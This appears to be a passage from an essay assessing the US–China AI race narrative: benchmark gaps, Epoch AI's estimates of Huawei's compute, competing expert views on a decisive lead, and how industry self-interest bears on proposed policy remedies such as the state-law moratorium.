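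In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a test of building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, but added that "the months are denser now", meaning that developers make more progress in each one.

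*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3% in October. This can be consistent with an estimated lag of several months, because the percentage depends on which tests are included. On one of CAISI's high-school mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but on PortBench they scored 44% and 78%. Anyone who wants the gap to look small can include more of the easy tests in the average. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

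The gap in compute is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3% to 12%. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite photographs of the cooling equipment on the roofs, and inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales.

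Horinger may not be China's largest AI data center, since Cottier and Bye think two others could match or slightly exceed it. Comparing single sites is also weak evidence about national totals. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, found a similar imbalance in production, with Huawei making roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI has received money from Coefficient Giving, which also funded some of the experts behind the chip controls. However, Epoch AI publishes its photographs and calculations, so skeptics can check its estimates.

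These estimates bear mainly on one of the race narrative's three claims, that the countries compete. They show that Chinese developers are within months of the American frontier and that Huawei is building on a large scale. They don't show what Beijing is aiming for, since a country can be eight months behind another without trying to overtake it.

The estimates are much weaker evidence about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which depends on how long AI-driven research would keep compounding. The compute gap is somewhat relevant, because a country short of chips would find it harder to copy a breakthrough quickly.

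Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to American export controls. This is only partial support for the controls, since nobody can observe how many chips Huawei would have made without them. The Horinger estimate weakens OpenAI's argument about the electron gap. Huawei has plenty of electricity in Horinger, but Epoch AI expects the site to have only about 141,000 H100s' worth of computing power in early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

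### Who accepts the race and who rejects it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that American actors constructed the story of a race to superintelligence. That wouldn't by itself show that the story is false, but he also rejects it because he sees little evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* agrees that China doesn't yet appear determined to do so, and adds that if there were a race, the United States wouldn't be guaranteed to win it.

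Arbel and Tokson's argument doesn't depend on who profits either. Besides arguing that knowledge leaks, they think a lasting victory would require the leader to conquer its rival, threaten it with annihilation or destroy its ability to do AI research. If that is what officials mean by winning, they argue, the public should get to debate it. A supporter of the dominance doctrine would reply that an overwhelming lead might let the leader coerce its rival without a war. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, partly because many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an AI could attack.

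Graylin accepts that there is a competition but thinks Washington has misunderstood it. He compares it to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his view, the United States is chasing superintelligence, the stag, by itself while China collects hares by using AI in factories and hospitals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as racing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry. Graylin's analogy assumes that one country can't build superintelligence alone, but he doesn't show this, and the people he is arguing with expect the opposite.

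Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, argues that the contest is real and partly moral. He points out that China requires AI systems to uphold "core socialist values" and that its surveillance technology is spreading abroad. Both facts would hold even if no American company profited from them. Yet Drexel, who works at the hawkish Hudson Institute, also thinks that neither country is likely to gain a lasting, dominant lead. Like Graylin, he notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Their agreement is more informative than agreement between two AI companies, because they want different policies. Graylin would narrow the export controls, while Drexel wants tighter limits on American companies' work with China.

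Other writers make a stronger claim about the race. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper produced in cooperation with Austria's defense ministry, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. But he also finds that open models consistently catch up with the frontier within months. If that continues, the advantage of finishing first won't last long.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China would cheat on any treaty, that inspectors couldn't catch it, and that the United States must therefore go as fast as possible. Hochberg has founded several chip companies, but that is no reason to think China would keep its promises, and a critic would still have to show how inspectors could detect a violation. The article's case for speed is weaker, because it also recommends strict controls on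 chips and equipment, which it suggests could preserve the West's advantage for as long as ten years. If so, the United States has less need to hurry.

They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that recommends those controls. Anthropic would benefit from the controls, so a careful reader might check that section more closely, but the section could still be right.

### Why interest counts more against a remedy

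A speaker's self-interest is a better reason to doubt the remedy they propose than to doubt the threat they describe. The quality of China's models doesn't depend on what an American company wants, and outsiders can test it. But the company chose its remedy from many options, and it often knows more than anyone else about how a rule would affect its work.

Suppose there are five possible responses to Chinese competition, each with a 20% chance of being the best. A disinterested adviser recommends the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so her recommendation raises a response's chance of being the best from 20% to 60%. A company that would profit from one of the five recommends that response 95% of the time if it is the best and 90% of the time if it isn't, so the company's recommendation raises the chance only from 20% to 21%. Someone could therefore be 86% sure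 that there is a race and still have learned almost nothing from the company about how to respond.

If the company's leaders believe that national survival is at stake, we would expect some of their requests to cost the company money. If every request would make it money, they probably chose the requests partly for profit.

Arbel and Tokson quote two supporters of the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The group's members and the lobbyist's clients stood to save money on compliance, but that is no reason to doubt that China is close behind, which CAISI's tests support.

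The industry's self-interest is a reason to check which parts of the moratorium the threat from China can justify. The moratorium would have covered many laws that have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as rules on software that screens job applicants. Requiring employers to tell applicants that a program scored them doesn't delay the training of new models. The moratorium would also have lasted ten years, although CAISI estimates that the lead it was meant to protect is a matter of months. A much narrower law, covering only state rules on developing frontier models, would have addressed the concern about China. The industry's wish to avoid compliance costs explains the extra breadth better than competition with China does.

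The moratorium might still have been good policy for reasons unrelated to China, such as the cost of following 50 sets of rules.

### Suspecting only one side

People who examine only their opponents' motives can become far too confident on weak evidence. Suppose the company from the first example warns of a race, and a chipmaker that wants to sell to China denies that there is one. The chipmaker would deny it 90% of the time if the race were real and 95% of the time if it were not. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the race is real and allows for both motives stays at 50%, because the two statements cancel out. Someone who allows for the company's motive but mistakes the chipmaker for a disinterested analyst, who would deny a real race 10% of the time and an imaginary one 60% of the time, drops to 15%. Someone who makes the opposite mistake rises to 85%.

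Graylin is right that the loudest proponents of a decisive advantage are AI companies and investors who want lighter regulation and more government money. He also discloses that he spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China. A reader who discounts OpenAI's claims because of its interests should discount Graylin's too, and then look at the evidence each offers.

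Graylin puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, well below CAISI's estimate from the same spring, and uses it to argue that chip controls aren't working. Part of his evidence is that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. But he also says that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. Customers may have chosen the Chinese models because they were cheap, so their popularity is weak evidence of how capable they were.
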